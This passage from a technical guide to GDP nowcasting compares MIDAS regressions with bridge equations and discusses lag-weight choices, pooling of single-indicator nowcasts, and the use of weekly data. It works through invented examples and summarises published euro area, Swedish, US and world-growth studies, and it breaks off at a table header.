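Mogliani and Simoni compared the cubic that falls to zero at the oldest lag with a cubic without that restriction. They simulated 200 quarters of data with 30 or 50 monthly indicators, of which only five affected the target, and a window of 24 months. The true weights fell quickly, fell slowly or were nearly flat. They measured how often each version identified the five relevant indicators.

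The restriction forces the weight curve to reach zero by month 24, so the curve can't match true weights that are still substantial there. When the true weights fell with the lag, the restriction helped the method identify more of the relevant indicators. The share it identified rose by 8 to 25 percentage points if the indicators were moderately correlated, and by 6 to 14 points if they were very highly correlated. When the true weights were nearly flat, the restriction lowered that share by 8 to 12 points and led the method to pick more irrelevant indicators.

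The test is about selecting indicators and doesn't measure how much the restriction changes forecast errors. It also used 200 quarters, more than most forecasters have, and Mogliani and Simoni advise caution about the size of the effects because so few of the simulated indicators were relevant. The direction of the effects is still useful, because a forecaster often knows roughly what shape to expect. Growth over four quarters is close to the simple average of weekly year-on-year growth over the newest quarter, so a 13-week window of those weekly rates should have nearly flat weights, and a curve that must fall to zero is a poor choice. Fading weights are more plausible when the target is quarterly growth and the window extends well into the previous quarter.

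In simulations by Ghysels, Kvedaras and Zemlys, restricting the lag weights to a curve could help even when the curve was incorrect, if the sample was small relative to the number of free coefficients. The midasr package includes a test of whether the curve's coefficients differ significantly from the free ones. With 13 weekly lags, the test compares 13 free coefficients with a curve that has three parameters. With 80 quarters of data, the free coefficients are so imprecise that the test may fail to reject a bad curve.

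### A rule of choice

A simple limit is one coefficient for every ten quarters of data, counting the constant and the AR term. By the formula above, this keeps estimation error at about 11% of the squared error.

- **Three values per quarter (monthly data).** With 60 quarters or more, use free weights on three months. With 80 or more, free weights on six months also fit the budget. For a window of a year, use a polynomial Almon curve. With only about 30 quarters, use the quarterly average.
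- **About 13 values per quarter (weekly data).** Use a three-block step function or a quadratic Almon curve, which need five coefficients in total and fit the budget from 50 quarters. Exponential Almon and beta weights are as economical but need the checks on starting values. Free weights on 13 weeks would need 150 quarters, or more than 37 years of data.
- **About 60 values per quarter (daily data).** Use a smooth curve, or average the days to weeks first.

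If the sample is large enough to estimate either of two weighting schemes, the forecaster can compare their errors on past quarters that were not used to estimate them. A small difference in errors is a reason to keep the simpler scheme.

If the estimated weights alternate between positive and negative from week to week, the equation probably has too many free coefficients, and restricting the weights to a step function or curve will usually help. A single change of sign can be genuine, for example when older months offset the effect of an AR term.

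If the lag weights change sharply when one new quarter is added, they depend too heavily on a few observations. The forecaster can check this by estimating the equation with and without the newest quarter and comparing the weights and the nowcasts. If the weights change but the nowcast barely does, the instability mostly makes the weights harder to interpret. If the nowcast also changes a lot, a weighting scheme with fewer parameters is safer, particularly after an extreme quarter like those in 2008–09 or 2020.

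Weights may also concentrate at one edge of the window. If almost all the weight is on the newest week, the search may have stopped in the region where changing the parameters has no effect, so the forecaster should restart it from several other points. If almost all the weight is on the oldest week, the window may be too short, or the indicator may lead GDP by more than the window allows. The forecaster can check this quickly by adding four weeks to the window. If the peak moves to the new edge, either the window is still too short or the weighting scheme can't represent the true shape.

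## Choosing between MIDAS and bridge equations

After choosing the lag weights, a forecaster can run both a MIDAS regression and a bridge equation on the same indicator, and must then decide which nowcast to use. The best-known comparison is by Schumacher, who identifies three differences between the methods and tests each one separately on euro area data.

### Three differences

A MIDAS regression estimates growth directly, while a bridge equation uses a monthly model to forecast the missing months and then estimates growth from the completed quarter. The bridge equation is more accurate if the monthly model is right, because twenty years of data give 240 months for estimating that model but only 80 quarters for estimating a MIDAS regression. MIDAS is safer if the monthly model is wrong, because least squares fits the MIDAS coefficients to GDP growth.

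For a nowcast, the monthly model has at most a few months to fill in, so its mistakes stay small. Suppose a noisy indicator has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months and 0.45 between months two apart. An AR model with one lag implies a correlation of 0.5² = 0.25 for months two apart, far below the true 0.45. In the invented bridge equation, this mistake lowers the effect of a one-point rise in month 1 only from 0.445 to 0.425 points of growth.

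The methods also weight the months differently. A MIDAS regression estimates its lag weights, usually constrained to a curve, while a bridge equation fixes the 1-2-3-2-1 pattern within each quarterly figure and estimates only one coefficient for each quarter of the indicator. Either restriction can be wrong, and the bridge equation doesn't always have fewer coefficients. With the current quarter and four earlier ones, it has five for the indicator, while an exponential Almon curve covers the same 17 months with three.

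A MIDAS equation can be estimated with the published months of the current quarter, while a bridge equation is estimated only on complete quarters. Both nowcasts still use the newest month's data, which enter the bridge nowcast through the monthly model.

### Why U-MIDAS contains the bridge equation

Once all three months are out, the indicator's part of the bridge equation is

*βX* = (*β*/3)*x*₃ + (2*β*/3)*x*₂ + *βx*₁ + (2*β*/3)*p*₃ + (*β*/3)*p*₂,

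where the *x*s are this quarter's monthly growth rates and the *p*s are last quarter's. A U-MIDAS regression on the same five months is

*b*₀*x*₃ + *b*₁*x*₂ + *b*₂*x*₁ + *b*₃*p*₃ + *b*₄*p*₂,

with every *b* free. Setting *b*₁ = 2*b*₀, *b*₂ = 3*b*₀, *b*₃ = 2*b*₀ and *b*₄ = *b*₀ turns it into the bridge equation, so the bridge equation is a U-MIDAS regression with four restrictions.

The same is true in the middle of the quarter. In the invented example the monthly model forecasts *x*₂ = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₁ and *x*₃ = 0.15 + 0.25*x*₁. Substituting both into the quarterly equation gives

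*y*ₜ = 0.135 + 0.2*y*ₜ₋₁ + 0.425*x*₁ + 0.2*p*₃ + 0.1*p*₂,

which needs no forecasts. With the example's data it gives 0.56%, as before. The invented MIDAS equation for the same date has coefficients of 0.42, 0.21 and 0.07 on these three months, a constant of 0.15 and the same AR coefficient, so the two equations are nearly identical. A monthly model with more lags would bring in older months, and the U-MIDAS window would have to be as long.

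The bridge equation is a special case of U-MIDAS, so U-MIDAS always fits the estimation data at least as well when both use the same quarters. It can still forecast worse because it has more coefficients to estimate. With a constant and an AR term, the five-month U-MIDAS equation has seven coefficients and the bridge equation has three. With a sample of 32 quarters, the formula in the section on lag weights implies that estimation error adds 29% to the squared error of U-MIDAS and 11% to that of the bridge equation. U-MIDAS then forecasts better only if the bridge equation's fixed weights add more than about 17% to the error variance. With 80 quarters, that threshold falls to about 6%.

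Schumacher estimated the models on windows of 32 quarters. In most cases, U-MIDAS with a single indicator did worse than MIDAS with an exponential Almon curve, probably because the windows were so short.

### Iterative MIDAS

Comparing MIDAS directly with bridge equations can't show which of the three differences matters, so Schumacher built an intermediate model called iterative MIDAS. It estimates the lag weights as MIDAS does but, like a bridge equation, relates each quarter's growth to the months of that quarter and fills in missing months with an AR model.

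In the invented quarter, the values for months 1 to 3 are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the last two are forecasts. Suppose the MIDAS regression has a constant of 0.1, an AR coefficient of 0.2 and a slope of 0.9. Its weights, from month 3 back to month 2 of last quarter, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which give a weighted average of 0.405. The AR term is 0.1, so the nowcast is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.405 = 0.56%. The bridge equation gives the same figure to two decimals, although its weights are 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.11.

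Another version adds leads. With one lead, as on 18 November 2026, when retail sales data ran through October, it relates growth in each past quarter to monthly data through the first month of the next quarter. Nowcasting the fourth quarter then requires data through January, so the monthly model has to forecast three months, November to January, instead of two.

These versions lead from MIDAS to the bridge equation by changing one feature at a time. Iterative MIDAS with leads differs from MIDAS only in forecasting iteratively rather than directly. Dropping the leads changes only which months enter the estimation. Replacing the estimated weights with the partly fixed ones then gives the bridge equation.

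### The euro area test

Schumacher used 71 monthly indicators from 1999 to 2013, including industrial production by sector, business and consumer surveys, financial prices and foreign data. Each equation had one indicator, and he re-estimated it on the latest 96 months before every nowcast. He made nowcasts at the end of each month of the quarter and compared them with those from an AR model of GDP growth. The test was pseudo-real-time, using final data with the usual publication lags imposed.

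The results here come from the 2014 working paper. The journal version, Schumacher's *A comparison of MIDAS and bridge equations* (2016), presents the same three differences and a euro area test, but its abstract does not identify either method as better. Its sample and figures may differ from those in the working paper.

The table gives the relative MSE of the median equation for each method, with the AR model as the benchmark. Months 1, 2 and 3 are the dates of the nowcasts.

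| Method | 2008–09, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | 2010–13, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.75 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Iterative MIDAS, with leads | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Iterative MIDAS, no leads | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| Bridge equation | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.75 |

During the recession, the typical equation's MSE was about 30% lower than the AR model's, whichever method it used. After 2009, most equations were less accurate than the AR model at every date, mainly because the AR model itself improved. In calm years, last quarter's growth was already a good guide. At the end of month 3, the AR model's RMSE fell from 1.50 points in 2008–09 to 0.32 in 2010–13, while the median MIDAS equation's fell from about 1.24 to 0.35.

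The choice of indicator mattered more than the choice of method. For the month 3 nowcasts in 2010–13, the relative MSEs of the MIDAS equations ranged from 0.96 at the 10th percentile to 2.52 at the 90th, and those of the bridge equations from 0.87 to 3.19. The two medians differed by only 0.50.

The next table compares the models in the chain linking the methods. Each figure is the median, across indicators, of one model's MSE divided by the other's, so a value below 1 favours the feature named in the row.

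| Feature | 2008–09, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | 2010–13, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instead of iterated | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Leads in the equation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Estimated instead of partly fixed weights | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Leads made little difference. Estimated weights lowered the MSE by 19–25% in 2010–13 but had no effect in 2008–09. The direct method did much worse for nowcasts made in month 1 of 2010–13. Euro area growth for the previous quarter is published in the middle of month 2, so in month 1 a direct equation has to forecast two quarters past the newest GDP figure. This longer horizon did no harm in 2008–09. But by 2010–13 the estimation windows included the collapse and the rebound, which probably distorted the link between growth in one quarter and growth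 two quarters later.

The first period has only 8 quarters and the second 16, so a few quarters can decide which method looks better. In Schumacher's significance test on the month 3 nowcasts, equations with industrial production or the manufacturing purchasing managers' index alone were never significantly better than the AR model.

### Averaging the single-indicator nowcasts

Pooling means averaging the nowcasts of many small models, here one for each indicator. For month 3, the table compares the median single equation with the plain average of all nowcasts from the same method.

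| Method | 2008–09, median equation | 2008–09, pooled | 2010–13, median equation | 2010–13, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | 0.68 | 0.61 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| Iterative MIDAS, with leads | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Iterative MIDAS, no leads | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Bridge equation | 0.68 | 0.57 | 1.75 | 0.52 |

Every pool beat the AR model in both periods, significantly so in 2010–12. With plain averaging, the bridge pool was the most accurate at all three dates in both periods. This is surprising for 2010–13, when the typical bridge equation was the least accurate of the four.

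The explanation is probably in how similar the errors were. If *N* nowcasts have unbiased errors with the same variance *v*, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the MSE of their average is

*v* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

With 71 indicators the last term almost disappears, so the pooled MSE is about *r* times the MSE of a single equation. Dividing the pooled MSE by the median single-equation MSE therefore estimates *r*, but only roughly, because some equations were much less accurate than others. For 2010–13 this ratio is about 0.3 for the bridge equations and 0.6 for MIDAS, so the bridge equations' errors cancelled out more. For 2008–09 it is between 0.8 and 0.9 for both, because nearly every model misses in the same direction in a collapse.

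Weighting each equation by its accuracy over the previous four quarters gave results similar to equal weights, and taking the median nowcast was slightly worse. Pooling also made up for the weakness of U-MIDAS, whose averaged nowcasts were almost as accurate as those of MIDAS with a curve.

The best single equations beat the pools, with relative MSEs of 0.14 in 2008–09 and 0.45 in 2010–13, but a forecaster couldn't have picked them in advance. The best equation in 2008–09 was a bridge equation using firms' production expectations, and it was not among the top 20 in 2010–13. Only six combinations of method and indicator made the top 20 in both periods, and all six used industrial production. Ten of the top 20 combinations used surveys in 2008–09, compared with two in 2010–13.

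### Other countries

Sweden has the closest equivalent to the euro area test. Ankargren and Lindholm (2021), in *Nowcasting Swedish GDP Growth*, averaged single-indicator bridge equations and did the same with U-MIDAS regressions. They used GDP figures as first published, though the monthly indicators were revised data. For 2016–19, the RMSEs were:

| Nowcast date | Bridge equations | U-MIDAS |
|---|---|---|
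| Month 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Month 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Month 3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Month after the quarter | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The methods differed only after the quarter had ended, and 16 quarters are too few to draw firm conclusions from that difference. Replacing free weights with an exponential Almon curve over 12 months, or leaving out the AR term, also changed little. Over the longer period from 2010 to 2019, the bridge equations did best with 5 monthly indicators and U-MIDAS with 12, so a comparison using only one of these sets would have favoured one of the methods.

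Ankargren and Lindholm also averaged the nowcasts from the two methods and a dynamic factor model, which summarises the common movement of many indicators. Over 2010–19 this average was at least as accurate as the best of the three at every date, and more complicated weights didn't improve on it. But bridge equations and U-MIDAS both reacted slowly to the pandemic in spring 2020, so averaging the two would not have helped.

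Karlsson, Mazur and Raftab (2025), in *Identifying Useful Indicators for Nowcasting GDP in Sweden*, did not test bridge equations, but their results show how much the indicator matters. They tested 35 monthly indicators from 2003 to 2023 in three models: MIDAS with an AR term, MIDAS without one, and a VAR that combines monthly and quarterly data. At the start of month 3, the average relative MSE across the three models was 0.50 for the best indicator, a survey, and 1.03 for the worst. For the survey, the relative MSEs of the three models were 0.46, 0.52 and 0.53, so changing the model mattered far less than changing the indicator. For the worst indicator, they ranged from 0.83 to 1.23.

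Across all three nowcast dates, 16 indicators beat the AR benchmark when Karlsson and colleagues averaged the three models' scores, and 23 did when they averaged the nowcasts. Some of these wins are weak evidence that the indicator is useful. At the start of month 3, MIDAS without an AR term scored 0.78 with the central bank's policy rate and 0.79 with the ten-year bond yield, but adding an AR term raised the scores to 0.98 and 1.00. The gain therefore seems to come from leaving out past growth, which was a poor predictor in a sample that includes two crises.

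Smith (2016), in *Nowcasting UK GDP during the Depression*, used British real-time data for 2006 to 2013 to compare bridge equations, U-MIDAS and factor models about a week before the first GDP estimate. The models were similarly accurate, and none consistently beat the average forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. Changing the target series affected accuracy more than changing the model. When Smith replaced the revised GDP history with a series of first estimates only, the accuracy of equations with purchasing managers' indices improved by 25 to 40 percentage points relative to a naive benchmark.

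In the Philippines the methods did differ in accuracy, but mostly because of the lag weights. Rufino (2019), in *Nowcasting Philippine Economic Growth Using MIDAS Regression*, used inflation, industrial production and share prices together to forecast annualised growth in the 12 quarters of 2014–16. The bridge equation had an RMSE of 2.24 points. MIDAS had an RMSE of 1.90 with step weights, which Rufino takes as evidence for MIDAS, but 3.18 with free weights and 3.27 with polynomial Almon weights. The version with beta weights didn't converge. A plain average of the forecasts from the six models that worked had an RMSE of 2.17, lower than four of the individual models.

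### Which one to use

MIDAS and bridge equations with the same indicator usually give similar nowcasts because they use the same information. Both weight the newest months of one series and multiply by a slope, and the algebra above shows how close the resulting equations can be. A different indicator adds new information, and pooling averages out the errors peculiar to each indicator, such as those caused by a strike that affects factories but not shops. Better lag weights can't remove these errors. A forecaster with limited time should therefore start by finding several good indicators.

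A bridge equation is the better choice if a committee wants to know which release moved the nowcast, or if the sample is short. It suits indicators that move with GDP in the same month, such as industrial production. It also handles a late release better, because the monthly model forecasts one more month, while a MIDAS regression needs a new equation for the unusual gap. Bridge equations also do better in the euro area results for a pool of many indicators, although no test in another country confirms that advantage.

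MIDAS is the better choice if the indicator leads GDP or if its monthly movements are so erratic that an AR model forecasts them badly. It also suits weekly data better, because a bridge equation may have to forecast many weeks. Iterative MIDAS is worth trying when the bridge equation's fixed weights look wrong but the forecaster still wants to trace each change in the nowcast to a surprise in the data.

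If neither case clearly applies, the forecaster can run both methods on every indicator and average the results. Ten indicators would require ten bridge equations and ten MIDAS regressions, each small enough to estimate in seconds.

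## Putting weekly, monthly and quarterly data in one equation

At the end of week 7 of the invented quarter, the weekly index has fallen to −1.2, but neither the bridge equation nor the MIDAS regression uses it. Both give a nowcast of about 0.56%, based on last quarter's growth and monthly figures that stop before most of the fall. The MIDAS regression can include the index alongside the monthly indicator, which adds two coefficients.

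### The full equation

With one monthly and one weekly indicator, the equation is

*y*ₜ = *β*₀ + *λ* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₀*x*ₘ + *b*₁*x*ₘ₋₁ + *b*₂*x*ₘ₋₂ + *d*₁*V*₁ + *d*₂*V*₂ + *e*ₜ,

where *y*ₜ₋₁ is last quarter's growth, *x*ₘ is the newest month of the monthly indicator, *V*₁ is the average of the weekly index over the latest four weeks and *V*₂ is its average over the weeks before those. The months have free weights. The weeks have step weights, so all the weeks in a block share one coefficient. A cubic curve that fades to zero would also need only two coefficients. With either choice, least squares estimates the whole equation in a single step.

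Leaving the monthly weights free and restricting the weekly ones follows simulations by Foroni and colleagues, in which free weights did well with monthly data and badly with weekly data. Garrón and Ramos rely on the same simulations in *High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions*. *Words Matter* uses the fading cubic on weekly series to estimate the rate that GDP growth should fall below only 5% of the time.

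The table gives the number of coefficients, including the constant and the AR term, and the extra squared error from estimating them, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Indicators | Weekly weights | Coefficients | 60 quarters | 80 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monthly | – | 5 | 9% | 7% |
| One monthly, one weekly | two blocks | 7 | 13% | 10% |
| One monthly, one weekly | 13 free weeks | 18 | 44% | 30% |
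| Two monthly, two weekly | two blocks each | 12 | 26% | 18% |
| Two monthly, two weekly | 13 free weeks each | 34 | 136% | 76% |

With 80 quarters, estimating the coefficients adds 7% to the error variance without the two weekly blocks and 10% with them. The blocks improve the nowcast if they remove more than about 3% of the monthly equation's remaining error variance, which is a low threshold. Adding a second pair of indicators would exceed the limit of one coefficient per ten quarters. Larger datasets, such as the 76 monthly and 36 weekly series in *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (2023), need factors or shrinkage, which pulls weak coefficients towards zero.

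### Thirteen equations in a quarter

A weekly series changes the information in hand every week, so the forecaster needs a new equation every week. The steps are the same each time:

1. List the newest published figure of every series on the day of the nowcast.
2. Cut the data for every past quarter at the same point. If the current quarter has one month and seven weeks of data, keep only the first month and the first seven weeks of each past quarter, along with the same earlier months.
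3. Calculate *V*₁ and *V*₂ for every quarter.
4. Regress growth on the constant, the AR term, the three months and the two weekly averages.
5. Put the current quarter's figures into the fitted equation.

The following week, the forecaster moves the weekly window forward and repeats the steps. The number of past quarters stays the same, but the coefficients change because the regression now relates growth to a different set of weeks.

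The table below shows the data that the thirteen equations use for the fourth quarter of 2026, with retail sales and the Dallas Fed's index as the indicators. It assumes that every release comes out on its usual day. The last column counts the weeks that end within the quarter.

| End of week | Newest GDP growth | Newest retail sales | Weeks of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2nd quarter | August | 0–1 |
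| 3–4 | 2nd quarter | September | 2–3 |
| 5–6 | 3rd quarter | September | 4–5 |
| 7–10 | 3rd quarter | October | 6–9 |
| 11–13 | 3rd quarter | November | 10–12 |

In most weeks only the index has a new value. In the first weeks of the quarter, the weekly window has to include data from the previous quarter, as the monthly one does.

Step 2 works only if the weeks line up across quarters. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* assigns each week to the quarter in which it ends, so a week that spans two quarters counts only toward the later one. It uses only 12 weeks per quarter, which drops at least one week from almost every quarter.

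### The invented quarter with the weekly index

The index's latest four weekly values are −0.2, −0.6, −1.0 and −1.2, which average −0.75. The three values before them are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, which average 0.1. Suppose least squares gives these averages coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1, and lowers the slope on the monthly indicator from 0.7 to 0.5. The constant, the AR coefficient and the monthly weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same.

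| Term | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | – | 0.150 |
| Last quarter's growth | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Month 1 of this quarter | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| Month 3 of last quarter | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| Month 2 of last quarter | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Average of weeks 4–7 | −0.75 | 0.30 | −0.225 |
| Average of weeks 1–3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Nowcast | | | 0.26% |

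The nowcast falls from 0.565% to 0.26%. The weekly terms account for 0.215 points of the fall and the smaller monthly slope for the other 0.09.

Averaging over four weeks also delays the response to a recovery. Suppose the index rises from −1.2 to −0.8 in week 8. The average of the latest four weeks then falls to −0.9 because week 4's −0.2 has dropped out, and the three weeks before them average −0.03. With the same coefficients, the nowcast falls again, to 0.20%, even though the index improved. A shorter block would respond faster but would also pass on more of the noise in single weeks.

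### Why the monthly slope changes

In past quarters, a strong monthly figure usually came with a strong weekly index, because both depend on the same economy. If the equation leaves out the index, the least-squares coefficient on the monthly indicator includes part of the index's effect.

Suppose *V*₁ and *V*₂ have each typically been half the weighted monthly average. A one-point rise in the monthly average then comes with a half-point rise in each weekly average, which adds 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2 points of growth. The monthly slope is 0.5 with the weekly terms in the equation and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 without them.

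The weekly index changes the nowcast only to the extent that it departs from what the monthly data already imply. A monthly average of 0.45, as in this quarter, normally goes with weekly averages of about 0.225, and at that level the nowcast would still be 0.565%. Instead, the index averaged 0.975 below that level in the latest four weeks and 0.125 below it in the three weeks before. These gaps account for the whole fall in the nowcast, which is 0.3 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.305 percentage points.

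In real data the constant and the AR coefficient would change too. The weekly and monthly coefficients are also hard to estimate separately when the figures cover the same days. In the example, weeks 1 to 4 overlap with month 1, while no monthly figure covers weeks 5 to 7, so the latest block can reasonably have the larger coefficient. Month 2 covers most of those weeks, so the weekly coefficients should normally shrink once it is out.

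### World growth from 2005 to 2020

Jardet and Meunier tested directly what weekly series add by keeping the method the same and varying the data. They condensed 151 monthly series from 17 countries into one factor, and 39 weekly series into either a single factor or two, one for financial prices and one for activity data. They then used a MIDAS regression to relate quarterly world growth to the factors, fitting a polynomial Almon curve with three coefficients for each factor.

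The test covered the 61 quarters from the first quarter of 2005 to the first quarter of 2020. The equations were re-estimated each quarter on all data since late 1998. The nowcasts for months 1 and 2 date from about the middle of the following month, so they use all monthly data for the named month and two more weeks of weekly data. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points of quarterly growth.

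| Data in the equation | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly factor and two weekly factors | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Monthly factor and one weekly factor | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Monthly factor and weekly financial factor | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| One monthly factor that includes monthly averages of the weekly series | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Monthly factor only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
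| AR model | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

(One of their tables prints 0.868 for the AR model in month 1, but their other tables give 0.686.)

In month 2, the two weekly factors lowered the RMSE from 0.52 to 0.42. Averaging the same 39 weekly series by month and adding them to the monthly factor lowered it only to 0.51. One likely reason is that the monthly averages leave out the newest two weeks, which belong to an unfinished month. Another likely reason is that the 39 series then share a factor with 151 others, including many purchasing managers' indices that dominate the factor.

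Weekly data did not help in month 1, when monthly data are scarcest. The equation with two weekly factors, which has ten coefficients, was slightly worse than the one with none, which has four. The equations for the first nowcasts were estimated on only 25 quarters of data. At that sample size, by the formula above, estimation adds about 70% to the squared error of an equation with ten coefficients and 20% to that of one with four. The equations with a single weekly factor have seven coefficients and did no better than the monthly factor alone.

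In Jardet and Meunier's significance tests, the gain from the two weekly factors was clear in month 3 (a *p*-value of 0.02), borderline in month 2 (0.10) and absent in month 1 (0.84). In month 2, the RMSE fell with both step weights (from 0.57 to 0.43) and free weights (from 0.52 to 0.41). In month 1, however, step weights made the equation with two weekly factors much worse than the monthly one, with an RMSE of 0.89 against 0.63.

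### Crises and calm quarters

Splitting the test quarters shows where the gain comes from. Jardet and Meunier's crisis episodes are 2008–09 and 2020.

| Data in the equation | Crisis, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Calm, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly and two weekly factors | 1.54 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Weekly series averaged into months | 1.45 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
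| Monthly factor only | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| AR model | 1.71 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In month 2, weekly factors cut the RMSE from 1.32 to 1.01 in crisis quarters and raised it from 0.20 to 0.23 in calm ones. The overall RMSEs match these figures only if about eight of the 61 quarters were crisis quarters. On that basis, the weekly factors reduced the sum of squared errors by 5.9 in those eight quarters, almost all of them from a single recession, and increased it by 0.5 in the other 53.

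With these errors, an equation with weekly factors still has the lower average squared error if more than about one quarter in 70 is a crisis, and most twenty-year samples have a higher share than that. A forecaster who cares mainly about ordinary quarters would do slightly better without the weekly factors.

The crisis gain is probably overstated. Jardet and Meunier chose their series partly by correlation with world growth over 1998–2019, so the selection used data from the 2008–09 collapse that a forecaster in 2007 would not have had. The test also used final data rather than the vintages available at the time. But the weekly data helped more when purchasing managers' indices were removed from the monthly factor, because those surveys had already supplied some of the early warning. With the indices removed, the month 2 RMSE was 0.56 without weekly factors and 0.44 with them.

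Jardet and Meunier's quarterly test doesn't cover the full equation above, because none of their equations with factors has an AR term. In calm quarters, the simple AR model was as accurate as any other once last quarter's growth was out. Adding past growth to an equation with weekly data might therefore make it more accurate in calm quarters, but they tested that combination only for annual growth.

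For annual growth, the equation used the latest quarterly GDP figure, the monthly factor and one weekly factor. In the 12th week of the year, its RMSE was 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.40 without the weekly factor and 0.50 with past GDP alone. By the 45th week, the three figures were 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07. These errors are measured on the data used for estimation, and adding coefficients always improves the fit to those data. In mid-April 2020, the model put world growth for the year at between −4% and −5%. The IMF did not forecast a fall that large until June (−4.9%), when the OECD forecast −6.0%. These comparisons are with other forecasts, not actual growth. Jardet and Meunier smoothed the nowcast over four weeks because it was volatile.

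### Google searches, week by week

Ferrara and Simoni test their thirteen weekly equations on growth in the euro area, the United States and Germany. Their weekly data are changes in the volume of Google searches, with 296 series per country grouped into 26 categories. For the euro area they combine six countries, for a total of 1,776 series. They calculate 52-week growth rates to remove the seasonal pattern, then take the change in those rates over 13 weeks.

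The equations also include a business or economic survey and industrial production. In the euro area, the quarter's three surveys come out in weeks 5, 9 and 13, and industrial production for month 1 comes out in week 11. In weeks 1 to 4, the equations contain only Google data. In every later week, they use the average of the quarter's Google data so far. Using only the newest week gave larger errors, presumably because a single week of search data is noisy.

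There are far more search series than quarters, so Ferrara and Simoni keep only the series that add information to the official data in a preliminary regression, then shrink the coefficients on those series. The table gives the RMSE for equations with official data only, Google data only, and both. The Google-only equations for 2008–09 do not use the preliminary selection.

| Area and period | Week 5, official | Week 5, Google | Week 5, both | Week 13, official | Week 13, Google | Week 13, both |
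|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2014–16 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Euro area, 2017–18 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Euro area, 2008–09 | 1.53 | 0.77 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| US, 2014–16 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| US, 2017–18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| US, 2008–09 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| Germany, 2014–16 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
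| Germany, 2017–18 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Germany, 2008–09 | 2.16 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 1.98 | 1.91 | 2.59 |

In the calm years from 2014 to early 2016, Google data added almost nothing for the euro area or the US. They helped in 2017–18, when growth slowed unexpectedly, and the combined equation was then the best at both dates for the euro area and the US. Only Google data are available in weeks 1 to 4. For the euro area in 2014–16, the Google-only RMSE was already about 0.30 in week 1 and barely improved during the quarter.

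Ferrara and Simoni conclude that Google data are more informative than official data in a recession. This holds for the euro area in both weeks 5 and 13 of the recession quarters and, by a small margin, for Germany. In the US, official data alone were the most accurate in both weeks. The recession sample has only six quarters. Because the data start in 2005, the first of those nowcasts came from an equation fitted to about ten quarters of steady growth, which cannot be used to estimate how searches behave in a collapse.

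The official-data equations are a weak benchmark in some cases. Germany's had an RMSE of 0.40 or more in 2014–16. A simple benchmark might have done better in that calm period, but the comparison does not include an AR model. The main test also leaves out past GDP growth. For the euro area in 2014–16, Ferrara and Simoni repeated the exercise with real-time data, adding past growth when it was available, and reached the same conclusions. They also replaced the two official series with a larger official set. The larger set didn't generally help in the calm period, but it did in the middle of the quarter in 2017–18.

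### State energy use with three frequencies

Garrón and Ramos test the full set of terms, including the AR term, on a different target, annual growth in energy use per person in each US state. The official figures take about 18 months to come out. The predictors are four quarters of personal income growth, twelve months of growth in electricity sales and 52 weeks of an economic conditions index for the state. The quarterly and monthly values have free coefficients, while the 52 weekly coefficients follow a fading cubic, which leaves only two to estimate.

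With the AR term, this makes 19 coefficients that all the states share, plus a separate constant for each state. Estimating each weekly weight freely would have raised the 19 to 69. One country's annual data has too few observations to estimate either number of coefficients, but Garrón and Ramos pool the states, which gives them several hundred observations from 1990 onwards. States tend to have good and bad years together, so the effective sample is smaller than that.

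They re-estimate the equation every week and test it on 2009–2018. The next table gives the RMSE of the full equation, averaged across states and divided by the RMSE of a forecast equal to the historical mean.

| Week of the year | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 30 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
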